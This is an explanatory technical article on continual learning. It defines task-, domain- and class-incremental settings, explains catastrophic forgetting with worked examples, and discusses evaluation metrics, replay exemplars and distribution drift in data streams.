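# Class-Incremental and Task-Incremental Learning: What They Assume About Changing Data, and Why They Store Exemplars or Grow Networks

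## Training on changing data and why networks forget

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that deals with non-stationary data, meaning data whose distribution changes over time. It aims to produce models that gain new abilities and keep their earlier ones. An ordinarily trained neural network that learns from one batch of data and then a different one usually loses much of what it could do on the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Much of the research concerns image classifiers in two narrow settings. In task-incremental learning, the network learns a series of separate tasks and is given the task's identity with each test input. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes it has learned so far, without being given the task. Many methods for these settings store some old training examples, known as exemplars, or add new parts to the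 network for each task. Whether either is necessary depends on what causes the forgetting.

Ordinary training assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, and that later examples come from the same distribution. This assumption is so common that people rarely state it. Statisticians shorten it to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If it holds, any small random batch is a fair sample of the whole, so an adjustment that helps on the batch also helps, on average, across the whole distribution.

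In continual learning, data arrive as a sequence of tasks, each with its own distribution, rather than from a single fixed distribution. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) attributes forgetting to this sequence, because training fits the weights to the current task at the expense of earlier ones. Within each task, the data are sampled randomly, as in ordinary training. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained a network on two handwritten digits at a time, presenting each pair as 2,000 randomly drawn batches of 128 images. But a batch of twos and threes represents only those digits. It carries no information about how to recognize zeros and ones, so an update that suits the batch can have any effect on the network's ability to recognize them.

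One remedy is to retrain the entire network from scratch on the old and new data together. Companies often do this periodically, despite the computation required, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Continual learning researchers look for methods that need less computation or that still work when the old data are gone.

### The parts of a classifier

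A neural classifier has a backbone and a head. The backbone turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called features. The head turns the features into one score per class. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes the backbone as a function φ and the head as a set of weight vectors, with one vector w(k) for each class k. The score of class k for an input x is the dot product w(k)·φ(x), which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A network can have one head for all tasks or a separate head for each task.

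The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of one class can rise only if that of at least one other class falls.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In the example just given, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

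Training takes many thousands of gradient steps. Each step changes all the weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch fastest. Old data enter the calculation only if the batch includes them.

### Forgetting with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Its prediction is w·x, its weights start at w = (0, 0), and its loss is squared error. Task A has one example, input (1, 1) with target 1. Each gradient step is a multiple of the input, so both weights rise together until w = (0.5, 0.5), where the prediction is 1. Task B also has one example, input (1, 0) with target −1. Training on B changes only the first weight, which falls from 0.5 to −1, leaving w = (−1, 0.5). The model now predicts B correctly, but its prediction on A has changed from 1 to −0.5.

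The model could have solved both tasks, since the weights w = (−1, 2) give −1 on B and 1 on A. Task B determines the first weight but leaves the second free, and training stopped at the solution to B closest to its starting point. Gradient descent, run until it converges, does this for any linear model with more weights than a task can determine. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on this property. The closest solution to the new task may not solve the old one. Deep networks can also represent solutions that sequential training doesn't find. Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their 2024 chapter that a network that forgets its first task when it trains on two in turn can learn both if the examples are interleaved, which rules out a shortage of capacity as the cause.

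If we keep A's single example and replay it while training on B, the loss becomes the sum of the two squared errors. This sum is zero only at (−1, 2), and gradient descent with small enough steps goes there. Simply alternating between the tasks also works. If we train on A until the fit is perfect, then do the same on B, and keep repeating this, the predictions on A after each visit to B are −0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8125, with the remaining error halving every round.

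Training can also reach that point without replay. Suppose the example from task A is gone, and only a constraint remains: changes to w must not alter the output for the input (1, 1). The permitted changes are then multiples of (1, −1), and moving from (0.5, 0.5) along that line until B fits leads to (−1, 2). Training on B has to use some information kept from task A, but this need not be the labeled example.

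How much a model forgets also depends on the angle between the tasks' inputs. If B's input had been (1, −1), at a right angle to A's, fitting B would not have changed the prediction on A. If it had been (2, 2) with target 2, the model would already have fit B after training on A. Evron and colleagues prove that when a single linear model can solve both tasks, there is no forgetting, whatever the labels, if and only if every angle between the tasks' inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through both tasks, the worst possible forgetting is proportional to cos²θ·(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle. This is largest at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

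They also proved two results that matter for designing a training schedule, both for linear models whose tasks have a common solution. If each task appears only once, the model ends up forgetting almost everything on some task sequences. If a fixed set of tasks repeats, in a cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks toward zero without any countermeasure. These results extend to very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, but for other networks they are only a guide to intuition.

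A softmax classifier with one shared head has an extra source of forgetting. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct. For a class missing from the current data, the derivative is always positive, so every training step pushes that class's score down.

### Stability and plasticity

Researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning in a network with shared weights, but they did not expect the effect to be so severe. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen showed otherwise in a 1989 experiment that French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that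 involve adding one, until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that involve adding two. Within one to five passes through the new sums, accuracy on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the old sums right. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because people who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forget the first only gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. He also found that the networks could get worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more.

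French argued that networks forget because many inputs share the same weights. This sharing also makes networks useful, since what a network learns from one example carries over to similar ones, but it means that learning new examples can damage what the network learned before. Most early remedies tried to reduce the overlap between the internal representations of different inputs, in effect pushing them toward the harmless 90-degree case. This reduced forgetting somewhat, but networks with sparser, less overlapping representations tended to generalize less well.

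This tension is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Stability is the ability to retain old knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to learn new material. Extreme stability is easy to get by freezing the weights. In the two-weight example, a model frozen after task A keeps its perfect score on A but always predicts 0.5 on task B, where the target is −1. Plain sequential training is near the opposite extreme, but its plasticity may not last. In the 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues cite evidence that deep networks can lose much of their plasticity after training on a long series of tasks. Most methods trade stability against plasticity in practice, but the weights (−1, 2) show that improving one doesn't always reduce the other.

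### Measuring what a network keeps

The simplest measure is final accuracy: after the last task, test the network on everything it has seen. A common companion is accuracy averaged over stages. Test the network after each task on all the classes seen up to then, and take the mean of those scores. (The vocabulary is treacherous here, because some papers use "average accuracy" for the mean over tasks at a single moment.)

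Accuracy averaged over all stages is nearly always higher than accuracy after the last stage. Zhou and colleagues report both for CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they fed to a network ten classes at a time. With plain sequential training, the network averaged 26.25% over the ten stages and finished at 9.09%. Most of the gap arises because the early stages have few classes and little to forget. A network that classified only the latest task correctly, but did so perfectly, would score 100% after the first task, 50% after the second, 33% after the third and 10% after the tenth. Its average over the ten stages would be 29.3%, despite retaining nothing from earlier tasks. With twenty stages of five classes each, it would average 18.0% and finish at 5%; the real network averaged 17.59% and finished at 4.83%. The choice of measure can also change which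 method ranks higher. In the same experiments, plain replay averaged 59.31% and finished at 41.01%, whereas Coil, a method that combines replay with imitation of the old network's outputs, averaged 60.27% and finished at 39.85%.

Neither number distinguishes a network that forgets from one that never learned. Perfect accuracy on the first task and zero on the second gives the same mean as the reverse. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a forgetting measure. If a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task k, then the forgetting of task j at stage k is the best accuracy on that task at any earlier stage, minus a(k, j). The overall figure is the mean over all earlier tasks. If accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages, forgetting at the last stage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Measuring from the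 accuracy right after learning would give 0.2 and miss the improvement at the second stage. For the other half of the dilemma, learning new tasks, the paper defines intransigence as the accuracy on the newest task of a reference network trained on all the data so far, minus the accuracy of the network under test.

*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that, in class-incremental learning, the forgetting measure can count confusion between similar classes as forgetting. Adding classes makes classification harder, so accuracy on old classes would drop somewhat even if the network forgot nothing.

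Most studies report two reference points that show the size of that effect. The lower one is the accuracy after training on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting, and the upper one is the accuracy after joint training, in which the same network trains on the data of all tasks at once. The table gives the final accuracies that van de Ven and colleagues measured in 2022 on Split MNIST (the digits in five pairs) and Split CIFAR-100 (the 100 classes in ten groups of ten).

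| Benchmark | Choice at test time | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 2 digits, task known | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Split MNIST | all 10 digits | 19.89% | 98.17% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 classes, task known | 61.43% | 78.78% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | all 100 classes | 7.71% | 49.78% |

The 19.89% is almost exactly what a network would score by getting the last two digits right and the other eight wrong. The 84.32% is only about 34 points above the 50% that guessing between two digits would yield. In the joint column for CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 29 points when the network must choose among a hundred classes instead of ten, even though joint training has no earlier stage to forget.

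Joint training shows how well a particular network can do with all the data, but it doesn't set an upper limit for the problem. Zhou and colleagues list a method with a much larger backbone, pre-trained on a huge image collection, that reached 83.39% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after the last of ten stages. A joint-training result is a useful reference only for methods that use the same network and pre-training.

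It is still unclear whether a drop in accuracy means that a network has lost what it learned or can no longer access it. French's review described networks that failed on every old item but relearned the old material very quickly, which suggested that much of it was still there. Later work found that forgotten material was not always so easy to recover. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) raises the question again for image classifiers, because accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of loss.

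Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, distinguished lost knowledge from hidden knowledge in language models. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two sets of invented biographies until it could recall every fact, and then on biographies of new people only. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When they overlapped with just one, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although none of its facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. Interventions on the network support the explanation that early training shifts all the old representations in one common direction, toward the new answers. This shift hides the old facts but barely changes how their representations are arranged relative to one another. A normalization layer,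 which holds the length of each representation fixed, reverses the shift once the network has learned the new facts. Changes specific to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting damage. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back. A forgetting score of 0.3 may therefore reflect knowledge that is gone or knowledge that a small correction would restore, and the network would need the old data to recover it only in the first case.

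## Task-incremental and class-incremental learning defined by what the model is asked

The 29-point gap between the two joint-training scores on CIFAR-100 comes from the question at test time, and van de Ven and colleagues built their 2022 definitions of the settings on that question. They describe each example by an input x, a task identity c and a label y that has its meaning within the task. X, C and Y are the sets of all possible inputs, task identities and within-task labels. Each setting is then a kind of function that the model must learn:

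- Task-incremental learning: X × C → Y. The model receives the input and the task identity, and returns a label within that task.
- Domain-incremental learning: X → Y. The model receives only the input, and returns a label from a set that all tasks have in common.
- Class-incremental learning: X → C × Y. The model receives only the input, and returns an answer that fixes both the task and the label within it.

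A task identity and a within-task label together specify one class among all those learned so far, so the class-incremental function can also be written as X → G, where G is the set of all classes. Most networks learn this mapping directly, without outputting the task separately.

A problem is task-incremental if the model receives the task identity at test time. Otherwise, the problem is class-incremental if a correct answer implies which task the input came from, and domain-incremental if not.

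### One stream of digits, three questions

Split MNIST can be run in all three settings. Suppose a network trains on the pairs 0/1, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and 8/9 in that order, and then receives a test image of a 7.

| Setting | What the model receives | Question | Correct answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | the image and "task 4" | Is it a 6 or a 7? | 7 | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | the image | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair? | second | 50% |
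| Class-incremental | the image | Which of the ten digits is it? | 7 | 10% |

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) posed essentially these questions for the benchmark in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. When the pairs are in numerical order, the domain-incremental question amounts to asking whether the digit is even or odd. In the task-incremental case, the answers "7" and "second" are equivalent because the second digit in task 4 is 7.

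The training data can be identical in all three settings, down to the order of the images. The labels may have different names (the digit 7 could be labeled "7", "odd" or "second digit of task 4"), but anyone who knows how the digits are paired into tasks can convert one into another. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) uses split datasets in this way. It divides Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20 classes. The model receives the list of classes for the current task in the task-incremental test but not in the class-incremental test, so random guessing would score 5% in the task-incremental test and 0.5% in the class-incremental test.

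The same outputs can give a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. Suppose a network with one output per digit gives our image of a 7 a score of 3.0 for the digit 1, 2.5 for 7, 1.0 for 6 and less for the rest. Its class-incremental answer is 1, which is wrong. The task-incremental question compares only 6 and 7, so the network correctly answers 7. Its even-or-odd answer is also correct, but only because 1 happens to be odd, like 7. If the correct class has the highest of all ten scores, it also has the higher score in its pair, so a given set of scores can never give higher accuracy on the class-incremental question than on the task-incremental one.

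*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) uses digits to show what class-incremental learning adds to task-incremental learning. A model learns to tell 1 from 2 and later 7 from 8. Each task is fairly easy, but in the class-incremental setting, unlike the task-incremental one, the model must also tell 1 from 7, which never appeared in the same task.

The domain-incremental question can be harder than the class-incremental one. A model that names a digit correctly can always work out whether it is even, but a network trained to answer only the even-or-odd question may not reach its answer that way. When van de Ven and colleagues trained jointly on CIFAR-100, the network scored 46.85% on the domain-incremental question, which has ten possible answers, about three points less than on the class-incremental question, which has a hundred. They had divided the classes among the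 tasks at random, so each domain-incremental "class" combined ten unrelated kinds of object, one from each task. They acknowledge that datasets split by class usually make unrealistic domain-incremental problems.

Permuted MNIST suits that setting better. Every task contains all ten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. The natural task is to identify the digit, whatever the shuffle. If the model is also told which shuffle was used, the problem becomes task-incremental, and if it has to identify both the digit and the shuffle, the problem becomes class-incremental. Ten shuffles then give 100 classes, so random guessing is right 1% of the time instead of 10%.

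### What each setting assumes about use

In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each input belongs to. A user might select the task, or the context might make it obvious. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of learning to play the piano and then the violin, where the player always knows which instrument is at hand. Because the model never has to compare classes from different tasks, each task can have a completely separate network, in which case nothing is forgotten. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that the real challenge is to do better than those separate networks by reusing in one task what the model learned in another.

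In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't told which task an input belongs to, but the possible answers are the same for every task. Examples include driving in different kinds of weather and recognizing objects indoors and outdoors. A self-driving car has to brake for a pedestrian in both sunshine and snow, but it doesn't have to identify the weather.

In class-incremental learning, the model also isn't given the task identity, but it must choose among the classes from all tasks. A model that first learned about cats and dogs, and later about cows and horses, must be able to tell a cat from a cow. A practical case would be an app that identifies birds and gains new species with each update. A user who photographs a bird doesn't know which update added its species, so the app has to identify the bird without that information.

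All three settings assume that the old tasks still matter. The usual tests also give every task equal weight, as if people needed each of them equally often. If a factory stops making a product, its inspection system can forget what that product looked like. If none of the old tasks are needed any more, training on the newest data alone is good enough.

The same images can pose a task-incremental or a class-incremental problem, depending on how people will use the model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on wrist fractures and later on ankle fractures. If the X-ray machine records which joint it photographed, the problem is task-incremental. If the images arrive without that record, the model has to identify both the joint and the type of fracture, and the problem is class-incremental. The difference hardly matters here, because a wrist is easy to tell from an ankle. Van de Ven and colleagues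 count a problem as task-incremental when the task is clear from the inputs. How clear it is depends on the images and the model, so the boundary between the two settings is not always sharp.

Real problems can also mix the settings. An object recognizer may have to handle new objects and new lighting at the same time. The problem is then class-incremental with respect to the objects and domain-incremental with respect to the lighting. The 2022 definitions allow for this by letting the task identity have several components, each with its own setting.

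### One head or several

Before 2018, researchers mostly spoke of "multi-headed" and "single-headed" experiments, and many still treat a separate head for each task as the mark of task-incremental learning. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) restricts the setting to networks with separate heads. Van de Ven and Tolias accept that separate heads are the most common way to use the task identity, but they object to making them the definition, because the setting is a condition of the test rather than a part of the network. A network can also use the task identity in its hidden layers. In context-dependent gating, for example, the network switches off a different random subset of its hidden units for each task.

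On Split MNIST, a shared head computes exactly what five separate heads would if it uses only the current task's two outputs, both in training and at test time. The two designs also have the same number of weights. The network that van de Ven and colleagues used in 2022 passes 400 features to the head, so five heads with two outputs each need 5 × (2 × 400 + 2) = 4,010 weights, counting one bias per output. One head with ten outputs needs 10 × 400 + 10 = 4,010. A domain-incremental head needs only 802 because every task uses the same two outputs.

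A model with five separate heads can still be used for class-incremental learning by choosing the class with the highest score across all the heads. These scores may not be comparable, though, because the heads were trained separately.

### Cases that test the definitions

If each task has only one class, the task-incremental problem vanishes, because the task identity already gives the answer. A head with a single output always assigns it a probability of 1, so the cross-entropy loss is −log 1 = 0 and there is nothing to learn. The class-incremental problem remains, and it now consists entirely of identifying the task. This setting arises when a face recognition system adds one person at a time. Methods developed with larger tasks can perform poorly in it. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Prabhu and colleagues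 (2024) that continual prompt tuning methods, which train small sets of extra input vectors for a pre-trained model, collapse as the number of classes per task falls to one.

A popular rule of thumb is that new classes mean class-incremental learning and familiar classes in new surroundings mean domain-incremental learning. This rule works once the function to be learned has fixed the labels, because what counts as a class depends on them. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, 0 and 2 belong to the same class if the question is whether a digit is even, but not if the question is which digit it is. Likewise, photographs of poodles that arrive after photographs of spaniels are a new domain for a model that separates dogs from cats, and a new class for a model that names breeds.

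Task identity is often available in training but not at test time, as is normal in class-incremental learning, where the training label 7 shows that an image belongs to the task with 6 and 7. The definition depends only on the conditions at test time. In domain-incremental learning the labels don't identify the task, so van de Ven and colleagues recommend that papers state whether the model receives the task identity during training. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) names these conditions separately. "GG" means that the task is given both in training and at test time. "GNs" and "GNu" mean that it is given only in training, with labels shared across tasks in GNs and not shared in GNu.

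The method in that paper also gets information about the task from how the test images are grouped. It stores a mask for each task, which selects the weights to use, and infers the task at test time. It does this once per batch, and in one version it uses all 128 images in the batch together. This assumes that the 128 images come from the same task, which is less information than the task identity but more than a bird app has when it receives a single photograph.

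Another borderline case is a system that contains its own task selector. *LTLZinc* (2025) describes task-incremental learning as needing a selector at test time to determine each sample's task. If the selector is a person or a switch on a machine, this description fits the definition by functions. If the selector is a learned component that sees only the image, the whole system receives X and has to find C, so it is solving a class-incremental problem when each task has different classes. It would be misleading to supply the correct task, test the rest of the system, and report the result as the whole system's score.

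### Instructions that name the task

The distinction between task-incremental and class-incremental learning is harder to apply to language models because their input can describe the task in words. They also have no separate head for each task. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) explains that they handle every task by predicting the next piece of text, so all tasks use the same output vocabulary.

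An instruction in the input can identify the task. Suppose a model learns to recognize cats and dogs in pictures, and later cows and horses. "Is this a cat or a dog?" narrows the choice to one task, so the question is task-incremental. "Which animal is this?" is class-incremental because the model must choose among all four animals. "Is this animal lying down?" is domain-incremental because the possible answers are the same for all four. One model might receive all three questions, so the setting describes how the model is used rather than the model itself.

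Researchers have mostly studied cases in which the model is told the task. The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that only three of 35 papers on continual fine-tuning dealt with class-incremental learning. Its table classifies every method for continual instruction tuning (training a model on successive sets of instructions and responses) as task-incremental, and one also as domain-incremental. The survey attributes the shift away from class-incremental learning to the fact that these models already generate text, so researchers can treat classification as text generation and don't need a classification head that grows with each new class. *Information-Theoretic Complementary Prompts for Improved Continual Text Classification* (2025) explicitly assumes that the model is given the task identity during both training and testing.

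In more recent work on models that handle images and text, the model often isn't told which task an input belongs to. In *CoPre-MoE* (2026), task numbers determine the order of training but are not available when the model is used. *SEARS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same condition, and one of its benchmarks is CoIN, which the 2024 survey had labeled task-incremental. Both classifications can be right if the instruction identifies the task. Wang and colleagues found that most tasks had distinctive instructions, but those of GQA and VQAv2, two collections of questions about pictures, overlapped. A system with a separate module for each task could therefore send a question to the wrong module.

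Their solution is to let tasks with similar instructions share a module. At test time, the system compares the instruction with a stored average for each task, turns the similarities into probabilities and adds up the probabilities of tasks that share a module. Confusing two tasks that share a module therefore doesn't harm the choice of module. In terms of the 2022 definitions, the system uses the task identity where it can be inferred from the instruction and treats the remaining tasks much like domains.

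The names are also used more loosely in this area. *CEM* (2024) divides continual instruction tuning into task-incremental tuning, which teaches the model to follow new types of instruction, and domain-incremental tuning, which teaches it the knowledge needed for new subjects. This division describes the content of the training data but does not specify what the model receives at test time.

### Definitions through sets of labels

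De Lange and colleagues define the settings by how the set of possible labels changes from one task to the next. Here {Y(t)} is the label set at task t, and P(Y(t)) gives the frequencies of the labels. The distribution of inputs changes in every setting. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already proposed a similar scheme in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, at about the same time as van de Ven and Tolias first described theirs.

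- Class-incremental: {Y(t)} ⊂ {Y(t+1)}, so the old labels remain and new ones join them, and P(Y(t)) ≠ P(Y(t+1)).
- Task-incremental: {Y(t)} ≠ {Y(t+1)}, and the model needs the task identity t to select the right outputs.
- Domain-incremental: {Y(t)} = {Y(t+1)} and P(Y(t)) = P(Y(t+1)).

For Split MNIST, the class-incremental label set grows from {0, 1} to {0, 1, 2, 3} and so on. The task-incremental sets are {0, 1}, then {2, 3}, and so on, while the domain-incremental set is always {first, second}. This gives the same classification as the definition by functions. But the label sets alone do not distinguish class-incremental from task-incremental learning, because a growing set also differs at every step and so satisfies the task-incremental inequality. The difference is that task-incremental learning also requires the model to receive t, which is also the difference between X × C → Y and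 X → C × Y.

The definitions disagree when the tasks have the same labels and the model knows which task it is in, as in Permuted MNIST with the shuffle given, or a car with a sensor that reports the weather. These are task-incremental if defined by the function the model learns, but domain-incremental for De Lange and colleagues because the label sets are equal. Treating a 3 under one shuffle and a 3 under another as different labels removes the disagreement, but then the setting depends on how the programmer numbers the outputs. The definitions also disagree when label frequencies change. If half the digits in one task are even and 90% are even in the next, an even-or-odd classifier still has to learn X → Y, but the condition that P(Y) stay constant excludes the problem from domain-incremental learning.

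Label sets have an advantage when the tasks differ in kind. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a task with five classes followed by one that predicts a single number. The label sets make it obvious that the two tasks need different outputs, whereas the function X × C → Y covers this case only if Y is allowed to vary with the task. Both styles of definition remain in use. *LTLZinc* uses label sets, and *Information-Theoretic Decoupled Prompt Tuning for Continual Learning* (2026) relies mainly on whether the task identity is available. The function is the better guide to what a model has to remember, because it specifies which comparisons the model will have to make.

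Neither definition specifies how many classes a task should contain. Korte and colleagues note that researchers have run Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. In the class-incremental setting, the model ultimately chooses among all 100 classes regardless of how they were divided, so guessing scores 1%. In the task-incremental setting, it chooses only among the classes in one task, so guessing scores 50% with two classes per task and 2% with fifty. A task-incremental accuracy on this benchmark therefore means little without the number of classes per task.

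## What each setting assumes about how the data arrives

The functions X × C → Y and X → G describe what a model must predict, but not how its training data arrive. Split MNIST presents every image of one pair of digits, then every image of the next, without returning to earlier pairs. This order is a convention of the benchmarks, and it strongly affects how much a network needs stored exemplars.

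### A stream as a changing mixture

Van de Ven and colleagues gave a general formula for the data stream in 2022. If D(c) is the distribution of task c, then observation i at step t is a draw from a mixture of all the tasks' distributions:

e(t, i) ~ Σ p(c, t, i) · D(c), summed over the tasks c

The weight p(c, t, i) is the probability that the observation comes from task c, so the weights add up to 1. The set of distributions determines what can change, and the weights determine how it changes over time. At each step, the model has free access only to that step's data and any data it has stored from earlier steps. If the tasks form a continuum, such as digits rotated by any angle, an integral replaces the sum.

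In joint training, the weights never change. For Split MNIST, each of the five pairs has a weight of 0.2 at every step. The standard class-incremental and task-incremental benchmarks are the opposite extreme:

p(c, t, i) = 1 if c = t, and 0 otherwise

The weight of the first pair is therefore 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 over the five steps. Its average is still 0.2, so the network receives the same images in the same proportions as in joint training, but in a different order. Both settings can use this same stream.

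Replay changes the weights of the tasks in the training data. If half of each batch comes from a buffer with equal shares for the old tasks, the weights of the five tasks at the third step are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0, 0 instead of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The buffer holds only a small sample of each old task, so it only approximates their distributions. If the weights of old tasks in the stream never fall to zero, the learner keeps seeing some examples of them even without a buffer.

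### What moves when the distribution changes

A distribution of labeled examples can be factored in two ways: P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x given y) = P(x) · P(y given x). P(y) is how often each class occurs, and P(x given y) is how often each input occurs within a given class. P(x) is how often each input occurs overall, and P(y given x) is the probability of each label for a given input. In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) classify drift in the distribution by which of these four terms change.

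| Name | What moves | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual concept drift | P(y), and P(x) with it | P(x given y) | New digits replace the old ones |
| Domain drift | P(x given y), and P(x) with it | P(y) and P(y given x) | The same digits with shuffled pixels |
| Real concept drift | P(y given x) | P(x) | Doctors redefine a disease, so the same symptoms get a new name |

Class-incremental data belong in the first row. When Split MNIST moves from 0/1 to 2/3, the digits 0 and 1 each go from half of the data to none of it, while 2 and 3 each go from none to half. Images of 0 still look the same, and "0" is still their correct label. If the same images are labeled "even" and "odd" instead, the change belongs in the second row. The two labels remain equally common, but the images labeled "odd" change from 1s to 3s.

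Lesort and colleagues describe P(y given x) as fixed in the first row too. This is strictly true only if no input could belong to two classes. A badly written digit, for example, might be equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. Such an image is always labelled 1 in the 0/1 task and always labelled 7 in the 6/7 task, but in the whole dataset it has each label half the time. Every label is correct, but no one could tell from either task's data alone that the image is ambiguous.

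### Remembering everything or keeping up

The choice of which distribution to test the model on is separate from how the training distribution changes. Lesort and colleagues distinguish two measures of performance. Final performance is the finished model's loss summed over the distributions of all the tasks, and it suits a model that its owner freezes before use. Cumulative performance is the sum of the losses during training, each measured on new data before the model learns from them, and it suits a model that keeps learning while in use.

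A model's accuracy while learning can be very different from its accuracy on a final test. Suppose a stream has ten tasks of 1,000 examples each, and a model gets the first 50 examples of each task wrong and the rest right, but forgets every task as soon as the next begins. It is right 95% of the time while learning but scores 10% on a final test of all ten tasks.

Class-incremental and task-incremental tests cover everything seen so far, whereas in a tracking problem only performance on current data matters. In spam filtering, for example, spammers keep changing their wording, and the filter only has to classify new mail.

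Suppose a filter must make one decision for all messages that mention a parcel held at customs. In January, 10% of them are spam, and in June 80% are. The best rule is to deliver them in January, which is right 90% of the time, and to block them in June, which is right 80% of the time. If the filter learns only from 100 June messages, 80 are spam, so it starts blocking them. If it also replays 100 messages from January, 90 of the 200 are spam, or 45%, so it keeps delivering them and is right only 20% of the time in June.

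It takes 134 June messages for spam to become the majority if the pool holds 100 January messages, and 1,334 if it holds 1,000. If half of every batch comes from January, spam stays at 45% however many new messages arrive.

If the test gave January and June equal weight, delivering the messages would be the better decision instead, scoring 55% on average compared with 45% for blocking them. If the filter received the month as an input, it could apply the right rule for each month and average 85%. A standard class-incremental benchmark has no such conflict, because the old labels remain correct.

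Old exemplars can also mislead a model when their labels are still correct but the classes now look different. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes. At one or two points in the stream, they transformed the images of earlier classes. ER-ACE, a variant of replay, had a buffer of 5,000 exemplars, a tenth of the training set. Its final accuracy was 68.76% without a transformation, 44.62% with one and 32.37% with two. Replacing the outdated exemplars with newly labeled images raised accuracy to 73.58% with one transformation and 65.27% with two.

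These gains come from both removing old images and adding new labeled ones. The repaired buffer with one transformation outperformed the original buffer with none, which suggests that the new images themselves helped. Ashrafee and colleagues also found that performance fell more with larger buffers. With plain replay, one transformation lowered the score by about 2 points with 500 exemplars and 19 points with 5,000. They suspect that a large buffer ties the network to outdated features. But the network with the small buffer scored only 34% before the change, so its score had less room to fall, and the network with the large buffer still scored higher afterward, 48% to 32%.

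Reservoir sampling, the usual rule for filling a buffer, is slow to replace outdated exemplars because it gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. If a class has appeared 5,000 times in its old form and 1,000 times in its new one, about five-sixths of its exemplars still show the old form.

Forgetting can be a mistake in a tracking problem, because old conditions can return. Traffic depends on the hour and the date, so a model that discarded what it learned about Monday mornings would have to relearn it every week. Korte and colleagues argue that the value of retaining knowledge depends on how well the past predicts the future. If the two are unrelated, old knowledge takes up capacity without benefit.

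### Streams without clear boundaries

The standard benchmarks make five assumptions about how data arrive:

- Tasks have clear boundaries, and the learner knows where they are.
- No two tasks share a class.
- A class never returns once its task is over.
- The learner can go through the current task's data many times.
- Every example arrives with its correct label.

Many methods rely on the first assumption because they run an extra step when a task ends. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight mattered to the task and penalizes changes to the important ones. Learning without Forgetting saves a copy of the network and trains the next version to imitate the copy's outputs. Some replay methods also choose their exemplars at the end of a task. With labeled class-incremental data, the learner can find the boundaries from the new labels, which it can't do with domain-incremental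 data.

Task-free learning drops this assumption. *LargeMonitor* (2026) defines an online version in which the distribution may change suddenly or gradually, the learner isn't told when, and the goal is still a low loss on every distribution seen so far. The term covers both streams whose boundaries are hidden and streams that have none. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses streams of four and 15 text tasks in sequence and withholds the boundaries from the model. In the Split MNIST example in the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues, the probability of each digit changes gradually, so the stream has no boundaries.

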